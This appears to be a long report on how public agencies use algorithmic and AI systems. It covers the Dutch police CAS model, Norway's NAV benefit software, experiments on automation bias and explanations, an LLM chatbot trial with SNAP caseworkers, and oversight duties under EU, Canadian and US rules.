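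By then the intelligence officers trusted the police databases more than they trusted CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that stored and sorted police reports and averaged the time windows of past crimes in a way they could check. The tool made no predictions. The officers looked for patterns themselves, decided what mattered, and sometimes checked their conclusions against CAS. They cut their advice to a single slide that gave no source. The head of their department said they should "keep these choices away from police management". The managers looked at their phones during the explanations but usually followed the advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the managers kept formal authority over patrols, while the intelligence officers gained much of the real authority.

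### Could anyone have explained the predictions?

"Knowledge brokers" carry knowledge between groups they don't belong to. Researchers had generally assumed that a broker can learn enough about both sides. Waardenburg and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this impossible, because even the developers cannot say how the model reaches a result. The officers therefore faced an "impassable" boundary and fell back on their own judgement.

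The equation suggests that the boundary was much lower than that. In a logistic regression, each predictor adds its own term to the total, so the software can compare each term with its value in an average square and list the largest differences. Suppose recent burglaries raise a square's total by 1.2, house prices by 0.3 and one-parent households by 0.1. Past crime matters most, so Fred would recommend patrols. One of his colleagues had asked for almost exactly this kind of list, saying that even a top three would be better than nothing.

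Fred could have seen from such a list whether a prediction came mostly from past crime or from demographics. He could not have read every weight literally, though. Areas with expensive houses may also have few one-parent households, and when predictors are correlated like this, the model can divide the weight between them rather arbitrarily. A large term is also not necessarily a cause. The data scientists believed that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning. They worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to police managers, so few people could challenge this belief. The users' ignorance came more from what the builders chose to show them than from the model's complexity, as with the Dutch tax authority's scorecard.

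It is unclear whether the officers' judgement was better than the model's, because the researchers did not compare them. The officers could consider facts that CAS lacked, such as a recent arrest. But they also deleted burglary predictions for areas with no burglaries the week before, which were the predictions most likely to be news to the managers. Checking CAS only after reaching a view had a similar drawback, because the officers could treat predictions that agreed with them as support and ignore the rest.

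The officers also put back the personal information that the police had kept out of the model to prevent profiling. One of the data scientists had suggested adding who might be responsible for a predicted crime, apparently without seeing that this weakened the safeguard. There may have been good reasons to name each suspect, but someone checking whether CAS profiled individuals would have found no names in it, even though managers were receiving names presented as part of its predictions.

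### Turning Norwegian law into code

The police brought in their translators after the data scientists had built the model, but Norway's Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) involved caseworkers while developers were still writing the software. NAV pays benefits to people who lose income through illness, childbirth or caring for others. Geirbo and Røste (2023) interviewed five developers, product managers and caseworkers for *Talking About Algorithms*, about a system for handling benefit applications from parents who stay at home with a sick child. Applications had soared when schools closed during the pandemic. The system was rule-based, although the researchers had expected a machine-learning model. It collects information from public registers and guides the caseworker through the decision step by step.

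NAV released some caseworkers from their daily work to join the project. Other caseworkers could post questions and problems on a digital platform, and those on the project helped developers, designers and lawyers understand what their colleagues meant.

The developers turned each legal requirement into a point where the software stops and checks something, such as whether the parent applied in time, has lived in Norway long enough, has provided information from a doctor, or is an employee, a freelancer or self-employed. Norwegian law was hard to arrange this way. The National Insurance Act's chapter on this benefit constantly refers to the chapter on sick pay, and while a person can look up these references, a programmer has to untangle them. The Act also had gaps. One developer described rules that cancelled each other out, and asked how the software should assess a 20% loss of income for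 someone who had no job. Caseworkers had presumably handled such cases for years, each in her own way.

Writing code can expose problems that readers of a statute miss. The Australian job-seeker teams had no such chance to find them, because nobody rewrote the software when the law changed. A developer who finds a contradiction still has to take it to someone who understands the law. At NAV, developers could ask product managers, caseworkers and the ministry. Geirbo and Røste warn that developers who don't ask may settle the question themselves, without realising that they have made a legal decision and without leaving a record for an auditor.

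Converting professional practice into code caused more friction. Many caseworkers used to read the whole application and form a view before turning to the details. The new system divides the case into steps and determines where caseworkers may use discretion. Some felt that they no longer owned their cases, or that NAV was telling them they had always done the work wrongly. The expert whom everyone used to consult might now have to ask a younger colleague who was better with the software. NAV could also lose some of the knowledge it was trying to capture, since people who seldom look at whole cases will probably get worse at noticing one that doesn't fit.

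The people Geirbo and Røste interviewed had several ways of understanding each other. Developers named things in the system with terms caseworkers already used, such as the "cut-off point" at which a person first becomes entitled to the benefit. They also drew decision trees to show where an application would fail. A data scientist tried to learn why a lawyer or designer was asking a question, because lawyers and designers often wanted to protect different things. People also learned what they could ignore. A product manager said caseworkers had to understand the law on administrative procedure but did not need to know that the developers used Kafka, a program that passes data between systems.

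The decision trees are the most useful of these methods, because both developers and users can find mistakes in them. A caseworker can trace one parent's case through the branches and object that NAV would never refuse her at that point, so the developer knows which rule to check. The Dutch intelligence officers could not trace mistakes this way with a coloured map.

Even so, NAV launched the system without a basic feature, a way for caseworkers to correct mistakes in a parent's application. One caseworker said that such mistakes happen all the time. NAV then added a tool called Punch, which lets a caseworker enter the right information for the system to use instead. Caseworkers had been on the project from early on, but nobody saw the gap until they used the system on real applications. This is a good argument for keeping translators after the launch.

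Geirbo and Røste's evidence is thin. All five interviewees had helped to develop the system, and the study did not measure whether parents received the right amounts or got them sooner. Caseworkers outside the project might be less satisfied with how well the developers understood them.

### When developers become advisers

NAV had planned for translation, but in other agencies the job may go to whoever is available. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who had worked on Dutch public-sector algorithms, ten in social security and one in education. Three were developers, five managers and three advisers, and several were also researchers. The interviewers asked who did what at each stage and where communication had failed.

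The interviewees mentioned developers 189 times, end-users 107 times, policy-makers 92 times and the people affected by the system 22 times. These figures can mislead because they measure what people talked about. If someone said that end-users were missing during development, the researchers still recorded a link between end-users and development. None of the 11 interviewees took part as an end-user or a policy-maker, so it is not surprising that developers came up most often.

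Dankloff and colleagues recognised the counting problem and built a framework to deal with it. The framework links each person to a role, skills, tasks, a project phase and exchanges of information, and an analyst can mark any of these as missing. This helps the analyst list gaps, such as a developer choosing variables without advice from anyone who knows the benefit. The framework does not map who talked to whom, which would require meeting records or emails.

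The interviews are better evidence that developers were deciding matters of policy. One developer had discussed with a municipality how to measure the model's performance, but two people on the developer's team made the final choice. A manager without a technical background relied on technical colleagues to say when a model was good enough, and called this "a bit of a grey area".

Whether a model is good enough depends on who suffers from its mistakes. Suppose that 50 of a city's benefit claimants are committing fraud. With one setting, a model flags 100 people and catches 40 of the 50. With another, it flags 300 and catches 48. With the second setting, investigators catch eight more fraudsters but also investigate 192 more innocent people. A developer can calculate both outcomes but has no special authority to choose between them. If the model instead looked for families who needed help,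 the second setting might well be better, because an unnecessary offer of help does much less harm than an unnecessary investigation.

Knowledge of the benefit also affects what staff count as a mistake. An adviser asked whether a "true positive", a person the model had apparently been right to flag, had committed fraud or simply could not fill in the forms. If earlier investigators had recorded both as fraud, the model would learn to flag people who struggle with forms and still appear highly accurate. A caseworker might spot this quickly, but only if the developer asked her how the records were made.

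Developers could not easily learn such things by themselves. One said the team did not monitor what municipalities did with the results. Managers were sometimes the only people on a team who spoke to anyone outside it, so they became translators whether or not they had the skills. One manager with a technical background admitted that, even as an expert, they sometimes did not understand the analysis of bias. Dankloff and colleagues conclude that developers often act as advisers without enough guidance from people who know the field. This fits the shift of discretion to designers that Bovens and Zouridis described.

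### What leaders thought frontline workers feared

More contact between leaders and frontline workers does not necessarily improve understanding. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three American agencies: six agency leaders, six research and development staff, two leaders of frontline teams and two frontline workers. Most of the agency leaders and developers wanted their agency to use more AI, and they tried hard to convince frontline staff.

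Developers believed that frontline staff resisted the technology because they did not understand it or feared for their jobs. One developer complained that the fear persisted no matter how often the agency explained that its tools would only inform decisions. But a frontline worker who had tested a new tool said that it needed consistent data, which someone would have to enter and check. She was frustrated with colleagues who said it only took the push of a button, because they did not understand the work involved.

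The study interviewed too few frontline workers to show which concern was more common, and some workers may well have feared losing their jobs. But a leader who keeps promising that nobody will be replaced won't hear about the data entry. The data entry problem was also hard to fix. At another agency, someone proposed filling in the fields automatically, but the developers did not control the system where staff entered the data.

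Frontline workers usually joined at the pilot stage, after others had decided what the model would predict. One said that her colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it. She thought they might be afraid of insulting the developers, short of time, or unsure what feedback the developers wanted. The developers could easily have mistaken their silence for approval. Frontline team leaders had a say somewhat earlier, and developers at some agencies asked them whether the most heavily weighted variables made sense. But a frontline worker doubted that people in those positions remembered what the daily work was like, and someone promoted to speak for the front line is likely to become a worse translator as that memory fades.

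Leaders disagreed about involving lawyers. Some wanted to consult them early, while one preferred to avoid them, believing they considered only the risks. A frontline worker worried about a tool that would help decide when children could return to their parents. She expected attorneys to cite a favourable score in court even when caseworkers knew of violence in the home. A lawyer on the project could have told the agency how likely this was and what to write next to the score.

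Translators inside an agency can do little if a supplier refuses to explain its product. A city council member noticed that a tool for rating roads prioritised wealthy neighbourhoods. When the city asked why, the company replied that the information was proprietary. Officials also told Kawakami and colleagues that suppliers sometimes added AI features to existing software in routine updates without informing the city.

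### What would show that a translator helps

Like the specialists in Garicano's model, translators can greatly reduce the training an agency needs. The caseworkers on the NAV project connected their colleagues' case-level understanding with the developers' system-level understanding, so no one had to master both.

The role is risky because only the translator sees both the developers' and the users' work, so nobody else can catch her mistakes. She may also benefit from being the only one who does. The Dutch intelligence officers rose from a back office to a place in management meetings by giving short, confident advice, and they would have gained little by telling the managers that it no longer came from CAS. Waardenburg and colleagues recommend clear limits on the role and close monitoring, so that translators do not replace the algorithm's output with their own judgment.

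*Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026), a Dutch dissertation on how public bodies design algorithmic systems, proposes a formal position of "system-level designer". Its other proposals are a specification that treats technology, rules and people together, time for reflection and learning, and checks and balances. Nouws argues that public servants underestimate their influence on these systems because they do not think of themselves as designers. The intelligence officers, for example, cut 56 locations to two, which affected where patrols went at least as much as any weight in the equation. A formal title would have made their role easier to see, but the managers would still have needed a reason to pay attention.

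An agency can find out with fairly little effort whether its translators are hiding choices. The translators could keep a log of what the model produced, what they removed or added, and why. A manager at the Dutch station would then have seen that they had removed most of the predicted locations, and later that the advice did not come from CAS at all. An auditor could also separately ask managers where a recommendation came from and developers how staff used their predictions. If both answers match the log, the translator is probably passing knowledge on, but at the Dutch station both answers would have been wrong.

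Translators should also pass corrections from users to developers. When NAV's caseworkers reported that they could not fix mistakes in applications, the developers built Punch. The data scientists, however, kept their method after the intelligence officers reported a problem with burglary times. An agency could count how many of the translators' reports led to a change in the software, and ask for written reasons when one did not. A low count over several years would suggest that the translator serves only one side or that the developers have stopped listening.

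None of this shows whether the translator's choices are any good. To test them, the police could have recorded two locations chosen by CAS, two chosen by the officers, and the two with the most burglaries in the previous month, every week. They would have had to decide at random which of these locations received extra patrols and compare burglaries only in the others, because a patrol might prevent burglaries and make a correct prediction look wrong. If the officers' choices had predicted burglaries better than both CAS and the previous month's counts, the police would have had good grounds to put the officers in charge of the predictions and to tell the managers that they had done so.

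## Experiments on giving officials more information

Fred, the Dutch intelligence officer, wanted to know why the police model had marked a square red, and said his advice would depend on the answer. Fieldwork at one station cannot show whether such explanations change what officials decide. That requires an experiment that gives explanations to one group, withholds them from another, and compares the two groups' decisions. Researchers have now done this with police officers, and have run related experiments with civil servants, caseworkers and recruiters, and found that explanations helped less than Fred would have hoped.

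The experimenters mainly looked for automation bias and selective adherence. Automation bias is deferring to the computer against the evidence. Selective adherence is following advice mainly when it matches one's prior view or a stereotype. An official with automation bias would accept a mistaken fraud score for any claimant, while one prone to selective adherence might accept it for a claimant with a foreign name and overrule it for one who reminds him of his neighbour.

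People often use the word "transparency" for three different kinds of information. Suppose a caseworker sees a fraud score of 17 out of 20. An explanation might show her that a missing payslip and a recent change of address raised the score. Training in the system's limits might teach her that the model does not take illness into account. An error record might show that of the last 100 people who scored 17 or more, 70 had done nothing wrong. The explanation gives her some case-level understanding, while the training and the error record give her system-level understanding. Only the error record shows her how often to expect a mistake, since an explanation can accurately describe how the model arrived at a wrong score.

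### Civil servants who overruled the score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a high school that had three new teachers and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the score and half that consultants had. All were told that the score was 95% accurate.

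Most participants ignored the score, whoever had produced it. In two studies with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third study, with 1,345 civil servants, the figures were 4.8% and 8.6%, so the officials trusted the algorithm less than the consultants.

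Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. By this measure, someone who followed every score regardless of its source would not have counted as biased, though few participants did that. The task also had no right answer, so the results cannot show whether the civil servants were wise to overrule a score they had reason to think was 95% accurate.

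In a test of selective adherence, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname in half of the cases. Among 792 members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in the expected direction alone. The difference was no larger for the algorithm than for the consultants. Civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when she had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%).

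The civil servants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was small and not significant (6.9% and 8.8%). The scandal may therefore have made the others wary of algorithms, though it gave them no way to tell a bad one from a good one. Some respondents may also have hidden their prejudices because the survey plainly touched on discrimination.

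### Explaining one recommendation

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested explanations on 124 Dutch police officers, using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own intuitive judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust. With so few officers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that explanations alone make officers reconsider.

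*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a newer experiment in which retired police officers and members of the public used a predictive policing system whose predictions were explained in text, pictures or both. The combined form raised the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions. No form helped people to trust the system only as much as it deserved. An agency that tested the combined form by asking staff whether they liked it could wrongly conclude that it worked.

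*Will Algorithms Blind People?* (Janssen, Hartog and colleagues, 2022) reports the most favourable result. The study compared people making the kind of decisions governments make alone, with help from business rules, and with help from machine learning. It found that explainable AI combined with experience helped people detect incorrect suggestions, although even experienced people missed some. Business rules and machine learning differ in more than how easy they are to explain, so this comparison cannot isolate the value of an explanation.

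Experience probably matters because an explanation is useful only to someone who can find fault with it. Suppose a model predicts burglaries on a street because there were three last week. The reason sounds sensible, but an officer who knows that the police have since arrested the man behind all three can see that it no longer holds. However, she could have overruled the prediction without reading the explanation. An explanation helps most when it leads an officer to consider a fact she knows but had not thought relevant.

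*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the aim as appropriate reliance, in which an officer neither stubbornly rejects recommendations nor complacently accepts them. An increase or decrease in trust is not an improvement in itself, so an experiment has to include both right and wrong recommendations to show whether an explanation helped.

### Warning people about a system's limits

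Officials might do better if they knew what was wrong with the system as a whole. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre came close to testing this with 1,411 recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked them to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or repaid money in a game, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

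One group decided without a model. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" model, which left out gender and nationality. The researchers told them that relying on it would keep them from discriminating. A third group used a "generic" model, which included both characteristics. The researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups with a model could see how much weight their model gave to each characteristic.

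The professionals were no less likely to follow the model that came with a warning. They followed both models only weakly. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation.

Even this weak reliance changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The fair model did not remove the bias in favour of German applicants.

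In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. It provides less evidence about the effect of the warning, because every group that used the generic model received one. People who had not read the warning might have followed that model more often. Every group that used a model also saw its weights, so the study cannot show whether seeing them helped.

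A recruiter who receives this kind of warning knows that the model may favour men, but not which of her 12 choices she should change. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

Explaining how the algorithm works may not help much either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine described an experiment in which people received an explanation and then used the algorithm for several rounds, but still did not learn to ignore its poor recommendations.

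*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with a similar sample of the general public. It finds that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and judged AI more realistically. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the bias. That is plausible, but the army selects its cadets as well as training them, so selection could also explain the difference. An experiment that trained some cadets and not others would isolate the effect of training.

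### A chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Some caseworkers now use chatbots built on large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer questions about benefit rules. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such a chatbot is wrong. Between May and July 2025, the study recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims, and may have to know the rules of a dozen programmes.

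Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the American food assistance programme. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which only elderly or legally disabled clients can do. A control group of 31 answered alone, and the other 94 saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's replies. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could make anywhere from 53% to 100% of them correct. This means the results should remain useful as real chatbots improve.

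Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly on their own, 57% with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with one that was nearly perfect. The last increase in chatbot accuracy added only three points because caseworkers kept rejecting correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

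The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They estimated that they had followed about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not vary significantly with its quality. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

The researchers also looked at the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how often a chatbot has to be right before it does more good than harm.

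| Questions | Answering alone | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Accuracy at which the chatbot starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

If p is the chatbot's accuracy on one kind of question, a caseworker's expected score is p × (score after a correct suggestion) + (1 − p) × (score after a wrong one). The last column gives the p at which this equals her score without the chatbot. The calculation assumes that the chatbot's overall quality doesn't affect how people respond to a suggestion, which fits what the researchers observed.

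On hard questions, caseworkers alone did about as well as guessing, so even a chatbot that is right one time in five would help them. On easy questions, the same chatbot would do a lot of damage, because caseworkers would abandon answers they knew. These estimates are rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the researchers sorted the questions by the control group's scores. If that group did well on a question by luck, the question would look easier than it is, and the harm from wrong advice would be exaggerated.

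Nava, a company that built a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, helped with recruitment. Its chatbot correctly answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions but only 76% of a sample of open-ended questions, which are closer to what clients ask. If its accuracy on easy questions were no higher than 76%, caseworkers would do better answering those without it.

Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement of 40% in accuracy in the trial. This must be a relative gain, since the average score with any chatbot was 70%, which was 21 percentage points above the control group's. Chen, Esposito and colleagues emphasise the benefit for newer staff in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, which Nava published with the trial's researchers. The weak link between experience and scores is a reason to treat that claim cautiously.

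### What an error record might add

Caseworkers could not judge the chatbot for themselves. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing them an estimate of its overall accuracy, or adding exact quotations from the policy manual so that they can check its answers. The researchers tested neither idea in this experiment, but are studying quotations in follow-up work.

Most evidence on how people respond to an algorithm's error record concerns algorithms with good records. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. An algorithm's prediction did not significantly change their answers, even when feedback showed that it was highly accurate. The Dutch civil servants also knew that the teachers' score was supposedly 95% accurate, but more than nine in ten overruled it. A good record alone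 does not seem to persuade people. None of these experiments tested whether officials who saw a poor record would become more careful.

A single accuracy figure might not help officials much. A caseworker who would get 49% of the questions right alone, and who learns that the chatbot gets 85% right, should accept every suggestion unless she can tell which ones are wrong. Her score would rise to 85%, but the 15% of answers that are wrong would reach clients unchecked. If the agency wants her to catch mistakes, it has to tell her where they tend to occur. For example, if it told her that the chatbot often confuses the rules for elderly and younger clients, she would know what to check when someone asks about medical travel.

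### A trial with real families

Participants in all these experiments could overrule the computer without consequences from an employer. They had no queue of clients, target to meet or supervisor to persuade, whereas an Allegheny screener who wants to close a call with a high score has to persuade a supervisor. Wrong answers about food assistance did not harm any clients. Some participants were not paying close attention, and 37% of the Los Angeles caseworkers failed a check on whether they had read the instructions. The researchers kept those caseworkers' answers because busy caseworkers also get distracted on the job.

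A short experiment also cannot show how people behave once a tool is no longer new. Digital Government Hub reports that use of Nava's chatbot tended to decline in a 14-week pilot in real offices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise a study by Stevenson (2018), which found that Kentucky judges released more defendants before trial when the state made risk scores mandatory, but that the effect almost disappeared within a few years.

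Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided many of these problems by running a 17-month trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county's child protection agency. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The teams could see a risk score like the one in Allegheny County for a random selection of households, but not for the rest. They were free to ignore the score.

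Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency investigated about the same share of families as before but chose them better. A combined index of harm, based on hospital records, fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That drop was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not specified the index in advance, so a repeat of the study in another county would be useful.

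The workers knew which kinds of information went into the model and what it predicted, but the screen did not explain why a score was high or low. Before the trial, they had worked through examples of when not to follow the score. Even if a child has no history, the law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score. A new report about a child with a long history should not be investigated if it does not describe abuse or neglect.

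This training taught workers the tool's limits in a form they could apply to each new family, which made it more informative than a general warning that a model may discriminate. The workers' notes suggest that the score led them to discuss changes in a family's circumstances, which the model could not assess from old records. The trial cannot show how much the training contributed, because the same trained workers handled families with and without a score. It does show that officials can use scores well without an explanation of each one.

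### Knowledge held by different people

None of these experiments varied who in an agency knew what, for example by comparing an office where every caseworker knows the system's error rate with one where only an analyst does. Most studied individuals who could accept or reject a recommendation but could not consult a colleague or get the software changed.

The Colorado teams came closest to sharing knowledge among roles. One worker looked up a family's records while another took notes, and the supervisor typically read out the score, so everyone heard the others' information before the team decided. In larger teams, the tool did more to reduce disparities between groups of children. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, and larger teams may have differed in other ways.

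*What is Human in Judgment?* raises a similar issue for the military, where the fault may lie with decisions made high in the organisation rather than with an operator who trusts the computer too much. It suggests laboratory experiments with teams. These teams should not consist only of caseworkers, because the OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to research and design policy could develop automation bias and selective adherence.

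The SNAP questions would suit an experiment of this kind. Researchers could put a caseworker, an analyst and a manager in each team and give them a chatbot that always gets one rule wrong. In some teams all three would see the error figures, and in others only the analyst would. Some managers would have to answer every report of a fault, while others could ignore them. The researchers would count how many clients received the wrong advice before the team corrected the rule. Colleen Taylor would probably have done well in the existing experiments, because she judged Robodebt correctly. Her warning failed at a later stage, which those experiments leave out.

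## What laws require staff to know

Colleen Taylor worked out for herself that Robodebt was wrong. Several governments now have rules on what agencies must teach staff who use such systems, and on when those staff must be able to overrule a result. The European Union has the most detailed rules for people who oversee AI, but in 2026 it weakened its general training duty and postponed most of the others. Canada's rules cover the widest range of software. The United States requires training for the operators of some federal systems, while Australia relies mostly on advice and disclosure. Nearly all of these rules place the duty on the agency, so if a caseworker does not understand a model, any breach of the law is her employer's.

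### AI literacy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed, from deployers, who use one. A benefits office that buys a fraud model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. Article 4, which has applied to both groups since February 2025, originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who operate or use AI had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

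The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this duty on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used, and whom it will affect.

The old wording was vague, but it would have let a regulator ask whether a caseworker knew enough to use a fraud score. The regulator can now ask only what the agency did to help her learn. An agency that showed all its staff the same half-hour video might comply, but it must also consider the context, so this should be harder to defend for staff who handle disability claims.

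According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller companies. This is a poor reason to relax the duty for a national benefits agency with its own training department. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission had proposed going further and removing the direct duty on providers and deployers altogether, which the European Parliament opposed in March 2026.

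### What a human overseer must be able to do

The AI Act asks for more where a system is "high-risk". This category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

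- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The first ability on the list calls for system-level understanding and the third for case-level understanding. The list does not require an overseer to know benefit law, so she could have every ability on it and still miss a fault like the one in Australia's job-seeker software, which followed its business rules faithfully.

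The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority could matter most. Australia's aged-care assessors had the training to see that a funding level was wrong but no authority to change it. However, the Act does not require the overseer to be the person who meets the applicant. An agency could assign oversight to one official at head office, who could override any result but would seldom hear about the cases that needed overriding.

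Awareness of automation bias is probably less useful, since a warning did not make recruiters and bankers follow a model less often in the European Commission's own experiment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already in use on the new date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that launches a model in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to appoint a competent overseer.

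### The right to an explanation

European data protection law addresses the problem through citizens' rights. In one case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated them a bad risk. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, reached that result.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the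 competing interests.

A benefits office might comply by telling a mother that she would have received €90 more a month if her registered income had been €200 lower. Someone has to rerun the system with a different income to work this out, but under the ruling the office can choose who. A technical maintainer could build the function once, and the telephone worker could read out the answer without understanding the formula. This fits Garicano's argument for sharing specialists, and it gives the mother something she can check against her payslips.

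The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. It is still debatable how far that reasoning applies when an official looks at a risk score and then opens the file.

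### Canada's four levels

Canada ties its duties to how much harm a decision could do. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister responsible for a program, or someone else chosen by the head of the department, must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, this is an online questionnaire with weighted questions on matters such as design, data and the type of decision. The score puts the project on one of four levels, which had these requirements in the 2023 version of the directive:

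| Level | Likely effects | Training | Peer review | Human involvement | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | None | Not required | None |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Documentation on design and functions | At least one expert | Not required | None |
| III | High, sometimes hard to reverse | Documentation and courses | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision | Deputy head |
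| IV | Very high, irreversible | Documentation, recurring courses and a check on completion | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

A department could also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the main changes as greater transparency, stronger senior-level accountability, and better testing and monitoring. The table is therefore a guide to how the levels work, but a department needs to check each requirement against the amended text. The government's guide to peer review requires peer review for projects at levels 2, 3 and 4.

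The 2023 text set an unusually clear aim for training, which had to equip employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system. It also required departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage and to check regularly that the system's results complied with the program's legislation. Such regular checks could have caught the error at the Australian job-seeker agencies. Legal advice at the concept stage would have come too early for them, because the law changed almost four years after the software went live.

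The scheme depends heavily on the score. Suppose a Canadian department built software to cancel four weeks of a job seeker's income. The department can restore the payment later, and four weeks is a short time, so an official might reasonably see the harm as moderate. If that put the software at level II, no human would have to make the decision. But a job seeker who misses rent could lose their home, and the official filling in the questionnaire might not know how often this happens. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that a department can't lower its level by adding safeguards, so it has one less reason to exaggerate them.

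### Training for American federal staff

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use and govern AI. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to detect benefit fraud, judge whether someone remains eligible, or decide penalties.

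Agencies must give operators of high-impact AI enough periodic training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough. On paper, this duty is stronger than the one in the new Article 4, because it defines what operators should be able to do and requires assessment as well as training.

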